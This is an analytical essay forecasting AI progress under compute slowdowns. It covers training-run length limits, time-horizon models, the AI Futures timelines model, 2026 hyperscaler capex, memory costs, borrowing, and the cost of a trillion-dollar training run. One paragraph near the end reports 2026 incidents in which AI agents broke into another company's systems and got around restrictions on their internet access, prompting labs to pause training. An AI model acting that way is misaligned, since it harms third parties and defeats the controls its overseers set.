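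A third reader expected AI progress to slow later than growth in computing power, because developers take time to learn how to use larger systems. He guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff immediately, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If growth in computing power slows by 2029, the effect on AI's abilities might therefore not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

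### How long a training run can last

Developers have also made training runs larger by letting them last longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Runs can't keep getting longer like this, because a lab that commits to a long run gives up the chance to start later with better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a lab wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g a year, a run lasting d years delivers effective compute in proportion to d ÷ gᵈ. This is greatest when

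> d = 1 ÷ ln g

With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, g is about 4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A draft of the analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, instead uses a one-year limit and projects that runs will reach it around March 2029.

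Competition may keep training runs much shorter than either limit. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker considers three to six months reasonable, because a lab still has a lot of work to do after the main training before customers can use the model.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training computation would grow about 3.4 times a year instead of 4.8. After five years, the largest run would be about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have been. That gap is less than a year's growth in effective compute at recent rates, so this limit alone would change the forecasts little. The limit would also ease if progress slowed. If algorithms improved by only 1.5 times a year, the best length for a run would rise to 17 months, and developers could make up some of the lost growth with longer runs.

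### From slower compute to later dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon to estimate when AI systems would reach given capabilities if compute growth slowed. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same period.

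In their model, the time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training. If 1% more effective compute makes the time horizon ε% longer, then

> growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, and that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better:

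> yearly growth of efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much more experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency can grow steadily only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

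> growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The time horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are continuously compounded, so halving the rate turns fourfold growth into twofold growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use another estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, if R&D compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which agrees well with METR's measurements.

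They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending on computation, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. On that projection, OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, it would be only two years, because AI makes more of the necessary progress before growth slows.

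### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between training compute and the time horizon in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods to train models of different sizes. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the time horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The largest models gained slightly less than the straight line predicts. If that levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

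This test supports a constant ε, but it can't show whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute, because the algorithms within each family stay the same. The assumption that they do is important because it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues also considered a version in which two-thirds of algorithmic progress comes from researchers' labour. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The gap between the versions is larger if spending stops growing. The next table uses their estimates and starts from fourfold growth in R&D compute and a time horizon that doubles every seven months. The last row assumes that algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a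 year, their estimate of the current pace, regardless of compute.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute grows 2 times a year | If it grows 1.4 times a year | Years from week-long to year-long tasks, at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 14 months | 29 months | 14 |
| Compute and a growing staff | 12 months | 20 months | 9 |
| Neither | 9 months | 12 months | 5 |

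Without a slowdown, the last column would be a little over three years in every row. Freezing budgets could therefore add two to more than ten years, depending mostly on a relationship that nobody has measured well. Experiments in which new designs helped large models far more than small ones, such as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, support the top row. The bottom row is also an extreme case, because researchers with no new chips would eventually run short of experiments to learn from.

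Recent measurements fit the simple rule less well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year throughout 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in compute doesn't obviously explain the faster doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, suggests that in 2024 companies began putting a much larger share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They can raise that share only until it makes up most of the total. If he is right, part of the recent speed-up will fade even if budgets keep growing.

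### Compute and revenue in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It forecasts when an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading lab's entire coding staff, will arrive, and when more capable systems will follow. In the model, computing power and the number of human researchers follow paths set in advance, and both grow more slowly in later years.

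With Lifland's inputs, the group's earlier model gave a central date of January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, and the newer model gives December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of that five-year difference. Including the compute that experiments need adds another year, expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding adds two, and updated estimates of other inputs add the remaining year.

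The slowdown in the model is fairly mild. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with 8 inputs instead of 33, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In his version, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then roughly follows the AI Futures path, in which annual growth falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Over the five years from 2030, compute still grows about 28-fold on this path, compared with about 5-fold if cheaper chips were the only source of growth. Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will give a date before 2036 for AI that outperforms human researchers, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress, or compute and staff both grow more slowly from around 2030 and labs find no new method worth spending on.

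In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that continued, it would equal today's world output at the end of 2031. Both treated this as weak but useful evidence that AGI might arrive in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo said he would expect AGI sooner if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less.

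In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue to the model as one of three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. The forecasters guess how much a leading company will earn when it first has an automated coder, then calculate when AI will be capable enough to earn that much. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising about 15 points a year. If slower data centre construction halved the index's rise, revenue would grow only about 3.2-fold a year. The forecasters assume revenue is currently growing 5- to 7-fold a year, less than Anthropic's recent tenfold, because they expect its growth to slow soon.

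But compute follows a fixed path in this model regardless of revenue, so the model leaves out the feedback from revenue to chip purchases that Davidson's work and GATE were meant to capture. The August update still used the compute path from December, although Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, had since come to expect higher capital spending.

Serving customers can also take chips away from training. In a reply to a reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters said that if trends continued, Anthropic's revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by the end of 2026, compared with $60 billion for OpenAI. They found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI. They reasoned that to earn that much, Anthropic would have to move chips from research and training to serving customers, or earn much higher margins.

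The forecasts moved earlier during 2026 mainly because coding agents improved faster than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both dates moved slightly earlier again in August. Kokotajlo's median now falls before most of the model's slowdown in compute growth, while Lifland's falls just after the slowdown begins. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments slowing it down.

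### If spending stops growing in 2028

If a lab froze its yearly spending, the growth of its computing power would slow gradually. Suppose its stock of chips had been tripling each year before the freeze, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. If the lab retires no chips, its computing power grows by a factor of 1.9 in the first year of the freeze, then by 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 in the next three years. Epoch AI similarly doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly in 2029 if capital spending levels off.

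On Edelman and Ho's account, lead times would stop lengthening because projects would stop growing. But a lab might never have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power. If it bought $100 billion of chips a year and replaced them after five years, the chips it had at any time would have cost at most $500 billion in total. On Nesov's account, training systems would continue to cost about $140 billion, and developers would not repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028 until about 2050.

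Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives the largest delay to AI's abilities. Under that rule, the time horizon would double every 29 months instead of every seven once compute grew only as fast as chips improved. Kwa's model gives a smaller delay because AI does more and more of the research. With inputs near the middle of his ranges, the model reaches 99% automation in early 2033. If compute instead grows by only a factor of 1.4 a year from the start of 2028, with his other inputs unchanged, that date moves to about 2037. Kokotajlo's median forecast puts the first automated coder in the same year as the freeze, so the freeze would delay later advances more than it would delay the coder.

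The philosopher Toby Ord expects growth to start slowing appreciably in 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, if compute growth fell from a factor of 4 a year to a factor of 2 in 2027 rather than 2028, every later milestone would arrive one year later. If it fell to a factor of 1.4, they would arrive about three years later.

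A lab could partly offset a slowdown in budget growth by giving its largest training run more of the chips it already had. Raising that run's share of R&D compute from 10% to 40% would make it four times larger, the same increase as four years of chips getting cheaper would allow. But the lab could do this only once, and it would leave a third less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

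## 2026: what is being spent, and how much of it goes to training

How long training budgets can keep growing depends partly on how much money is already going into AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capex, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles these figures from the companies' earnings reports. The four companies spent almost as much in those three months as in the whole of 2024, though very little of that quarter's spending pays for any one training run.

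### The totals and why they differ

The four companies raised their spending plans during 2026, then lowered them slightly in October.

| Plan for 2026, as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | Over $640 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
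| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft cut its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the October total doesn't show that the companies wanted less capacity. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. All the guidance for 2027 is for higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

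Other published totals count different companies. The market research firm TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) puts TrendForce's October forecast for all nine at $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The credit rating agency Moody's counts the five American companies and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* puts Moody's forecast at over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

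The Chinese companies probably don't account for the whole difference. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast that the nine companies would spend $830 billion, with Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spending about $740 billion of it. That left about $90 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. TrendForce also expected Amazon and Microsoft to spend more than they now plan to. It raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, partly because some suppliers were demanding payment in advance, which moves spending to an earlier year without adding any chips.

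Some forecasters try to count only the part of capex that is for AI. The news agency ANI reports that the investment bank UBS expects large technology companies to spend over $600 billion on AI in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* gives 2027 forecasts of $1.4 trillion from JPMorgan and $1.2 trillion from Goldman Sachs. The research firm Gartner has the widest count, which includes AI infrastructure bought by anyone in the world. Business Standard reports that Gartner's total for 2026 is $1.56 trillion, of which only about a third is for servers designed for AI.

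| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | AI capex of large technology companies | Over $600 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Moody's | All capex of six US companies | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI capex of the largest cloud companies | $800 billion (implied by its growth rate) | $1.2 trillion |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | Over $700 billion (implied) | $1.4 trillion |
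| TrendForce | All capex of five US and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

The most useful series for measuring growth is one that covers the same kind of company every year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* does this for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their capital expenditure was $154 billion in 2023. It grew by 56% to $241 billion in 2024, by 73% to $416 billion in 2025 and by 87% to $777 billion in 2026, although the last figure must be partly an estimate because the year isn't over.

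### Growth to 2027, then a plateau

Most forecasters expect this acceleration to end within two years. JPMorgan's strategists think AI-related capex will level off in 2028, and that at some point in late 2027 or early 2028 companies will expect no increase in spending from one quarter to the next. They also expect the industry to spend $7 trillion on 151 GW of data centres between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as their forecast for 2027, which implies five years of high spending with almost no growth.

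ICICI Bank forecasts that the five US companies will spend $729 billion in 2026 and $1.07 trillion in 2027, according to NDTV Profit. It expects spending to rise to $1.18 trillion in 2028 and stay within about 3% of that until 2030. Vanguard's forecast follows nearly the same pattern. It is an average of analysts' estimates, and ICICI may have drawn on the same analysts, so the two could amount to a single forecast.

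*算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), on China National Radio's website, 央广网, reports some gloomier views. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capex to drop to 12% in 2028. Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics has considered a case in which AI investment falls by about 10% that year, which she thinks could take 0.1 percentage points off US economic growth. Alibaba has said it may reduce its target of more than 20 GW of data centres.

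The agreement on 2028 deserves some weight, because these forecasters all see that spending has outgrown the companies' cash. But analysts have a poor recent record of forecasting this spending. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight companies. A year later, TrendForce's figure for the same eight plus ByteDance was $957 billion, and ByteDance can explain only a small part of the increase. If analysts missed by that much over one year, their forecasts of flat spending two to four years ahead mostly show that they can't yet see where more money would come from.

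Forecasts for 2027 also differ. Goldman Sachs expects 50% growth, while the London research firm Entext expects about 25%, which would be slower than in any year since 2023.

### Compared with the economy

US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026. By Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' capex was 0.8% of GDP in 2024, 1.4% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, and is forecast to reach about 3.3% in 2027. Capex for the nine companies TrendForce covers is equal to 3% of US GDP in 2026 and would be about 4.5% in 2027. By Aschenbrenner's figures, that 2027 share would be slightly larger than the share of British GDP invested in railways in an average year of the 1840s. Not all of the nine companies' spending is in the US, however, because four of them are Chinese and the American ones build all over the world.

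Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP for a single training run would now be about $320 billion. The whole industry's spending passed that share only in 2025. Alphabet alone might reach it by 2027. Analysts expect the company to spend $322 billion that year, or 0.96% of GDP, but that will cover everything it needs for its search engine, cloud customers and research.

### How much is higher prices

Part of the growth in capex comes from higher prices for parts, above all memory. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory close to the processor, and the servers that hold them need additional memory and storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make the same memory about six times as expensive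 as in mid-2025. Storage drives would cost about four and a half times as much as they did then.

Estimates of memory's share of capex vary widely. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30 percent of hyperscaler spending this year*, estimate that it rose from about 8% in 2023 and 2024 to 30% in 2026. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* puts memory at roughly 30% of data centre investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. TrendForce estimates 47% and 68% for the same two years.

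TrendForce's figures are hard to reconcile with its own forecasts for servers. If nine companies spent 68% of $1.5 trillion on memory in 2027, that would be over $1 trillion. TrendForce expects all the servers sold in the world that year, including everything inside them, to cost about $1.1 trillion. Memory would then make up about 90% of the total value of those servers, whereas Deloitte puts it at a quarter of the cost of parts in an AI server rack. The lower estimates are more believable.

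Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* shows that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025. This figure leaves out chip designers' profits, the rest of the server and the building, so it doesn't conflict with the others.

By a rough calculation, higher component prices account for nearly a quarter of the planned increase in Microsoft's capex for 2026. *AI memory crunch sends storage stocks higher* reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, attributed about $25 billion of the planned $190 billion to those prices. TrendForce took $190 billion to be growth of about 130%, which implies an increase of about $107 billion.

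The second applies SemiAnalysis's shares to Vanguard's totals. Memory spending rises from about $19 billion in 2024 to $233 billion in 2026, and that rise makes up 40% of the increase in capex over those two years. Some of the extra money bought more memory, so 40% is an upper limit on the share due to higher memory prices, though other parts have also become more expensive. Deloitte says memory makers were shipping only slightly more and most of their sales growth came from higher prices.

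If inflation accounted for between a quarter and two-fifths of the growth in hyperscalers' capex in 2026, their capex rose by 52% to 65% at constant prices, compared with 87% before adjusting for inflation. Computation has still grown faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while capex roughly doubled. This suggests that a dollar of capex bought about 1.2 times as much computation as the year before. That ratio is usually 1.35 or more.

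TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped rises by only 36%. The average server would cost about 41% more. Newer servers also do more work, so this isn't a 41% rise in the price of computation. By contrast, Dell doubled its revenue from AI servers in the year to July 2026 mainly by selling more of them.

Pressure from memory prices may ease during 2027. *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*, in the online edition of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reports that Chinese cloud companies have reduced their memory orders because they can't get enough AI chips to go with them. TrendForce now expects flash storage prices to fall in 2027 and prices for DRAM, the main working memory, to stop rising in the second half. If so, a plateau in spending would limit growth in computation less than it would if memory prices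 kept rising.

### Who pays

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits. Capex took a little over a third of the five US companies' operating cash flow between 2018 and 2021, and 45% between 2022 and 2025. ICICI expects it to take 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027.

Moody's calculates that its six companies had $644 billion left after dividends in the year to June 2026, over $150 billion less than they will spend this year. Fitzgerald's four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after capex, in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Microsoft was the only one of the four with any free cash flow. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that in that quarter Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in, borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion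 by selling shares.

Borrowing makes up most of the difference. According to figures from the rating agency Fitch, reported by the German investors' site Aktiencheck in *KI-Anleihen*, the five US companies sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November. JPMorgan counts bonds from all companies focused on AI, but only those of good credit quality, and puts the total at $368 billion for 2026 and $450 billion for 2027. ICICI estimates AI debt of all kinds at $489 billion to $570 billion for 2026.

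Much of what the companies owe doesn't appear as debt. In mid-2026, the five had about $770 billion of debt as Moody's measures it, and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that this measure mostly leaves out. About $1 trillion of those commitments are data-centre leases that haven't started yet. Meta, for example, is putting up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Such commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but they would also make a fall in demand more damaging to the companies.

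Lenders have become a little more cautious. A 30-year bond that Meta sold in November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, 0.9 points more than a similar bond in April. On $10 billion of borrowing, the extra cost is $90 million a year, a trivial sum for a company whose capex is about $140 billion. Interest rates would have to rise much further before they alone deterred the largest companies. JPMorgan is more concerned about how much companies can borrow. It thinks the bond markets are close to their limit and that companies will have to put in $2.9 trillion of their own and shareholders' money over five years.

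*AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P expects negative free cash flow at all five companies and at SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. UBS says investors expect a recovery in 2028. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan". Moody's agrees that most of these companies can take on more debt, but sees more danger for smaller cloud companies and for the banks and private funds that lend to them.

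Revenue from customers eventually has to cover this spending. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest to data centres, which last between 7 and 40. If all five companies divide their capex the same way and the buildings last 20 years, each $100 billion of capex adds $12.6 billion a year in depreciation. Under these assumptions and ICICI's forecast, depreciation on the assets they buy from 2026 to 2030 would be about $680 billion in 2030 alone, and electricity would be an additional cost.

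AI labs' revenue is still far below that. Anthropic's had reached nearly $45 billion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the companies that rent out computers have other customers too, and their sales are growing quickly. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Returns like these help explain why companies keep building, though the money comes from renting out computers for any purpose.

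### From the industry's bill to one model

The labs plan to spend enough to matter to the cloud companies. Press reports have put OpenAI's planned spending on computation through 2030 at $600 billion, then $750 billion, and most recently $856 billion. These plans are much less certain than the capex in company accounts. OpenAI can spend this much only if its revenue grows or investors keep supplying money.

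OpenAI in 2024 is still the best-documented case of how much of a company's computing budget goes to a single training run. It spent about $7 billion on computation that year. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million.

| Sum in 2024 | Amount | GPT-4.5's run as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex | $241 billion | 0.17% |
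| OpenAI's spending on computation | About $7 billion | 6% |
| Its R&D compute | $5 billion | 8% |
| All its final runs of released models | About $500 million | 80% |

The first row only compares sizes, because OpenAI rents its computers, but the other three percentages are shares of OpenAI's spending. Even the final training run for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, used a small part of the company's research budget, and all the other final runs together cost only a quarter as much.

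No public estimate divides OpenAI's or Anthropic's computation for 2026 in this way. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computation in 2026, so if its largest training run took the same share as in 2024, that run would cost about $3 billion. The real figure could well be lower, since the most expensive run in Epoch AI's estimates by July 2026 would have cost roughly $800 million at rental prices, or 1.6% of OpenAI's planned spending.

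Training's share of spending may have fallen since 2024, because labs now have many more customers to serve and also use chips to run AI agents for their own researchers. But developers now put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which outsiders may be undercounting, and this would raise the share. Nobody outside the labs can say which effect is larger.

If the 2024 share held, OpenAI's reported plans would still lead to training runs that cost far less than $1 trillion. The table assumes that each total covers 2026 to 2030, that OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, and that its spending then grows by the same factor every year.

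| Reported total through 2030 | Yearly growth needed | Bill in 2030 | Largest run, at 6% of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45 times | $220 billion | $13 billion |
| $750 billion | 1.57 times | $304 billion | $18 billion |
| $856 billion | 1.65 times | $366 billion | $22 billion |

OpenAI's bill roughly tripled in 2026, but even the most ambitious plan has it growing much more slowly from now on. The planned growth is also slower than that of the cost of the largest training runs, which has risen by a factor of 2.4 a year. To keep to that trend, OpenAI would have to spend a larger share of its bill on its largest run each year. Even if it spent the entire $856 billion on one model, that model would cost less than $1 trillion.

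In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training even though they had the chips and could pay for them. In August, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models with tools, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access.

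### What a trillion-dollar run would require

The yearly capex behind a $1 trillion training run depends on the share of the industry's computing that the run takes:

> yearly capex = $1 trillion ÷ share of the year's computing

This holds when capex is flat, because the value that equipment loses to wear and aging each year roughly equals what companies spend on new equipment. When capex is rising, most of the machines in use were bought in years when companies spent less, so the industry has to buy more to support the same run. If machines last six years and capex grows 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, the industry has to spend 2.4 times as much as it would if capex were flat.

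If a trillion-dollar training run cost the same share of capex as GPT-4.5 did in 2024, capex would be about $600 trillion, around five times world output in 2026. A more generous assumption is that a single lab controls a quarter of the industry's computing power, a little more than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined at the end of 2025.

| What the lab does with its quarter | Run's share of all computing | Capex needed if flat | If growing 60% a year |
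|---|---|---|---|
| Divides it as OpenAI did in 2024 | 1.5% | $68 trillion | $163 trillion |
| Puts a fifth into one run | 5% | $20 trillion | $48 trillion |
| Puts two-fifths into one run | 10% | $10 trillion | $24 trillion |
| Puts everything into one run | 25% | $4 trillion | $9.6 trillion |

The scenario in the last row is impossible for a lab that wants to keep its customers, and it still needs almost three times the capex that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. In ICICI's plateau scenario, capex reaches only $1.2 trillion in 2030, and a trillion-dollar run would take more than four-fifths of the industry's computing for a year. No company could get that share while others were competing for the same chips, though a government that seized every data centre could.

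A trillion-dollar cluster is much more attainable. A company that built one over three years would spend about $333 billion a year, slightly more than analysts expect Alphabet to spend in 2027. But Alphabet would have to stop buying equipment for anything else, and the machines would arrive over several years because the largest projects have long lead times.
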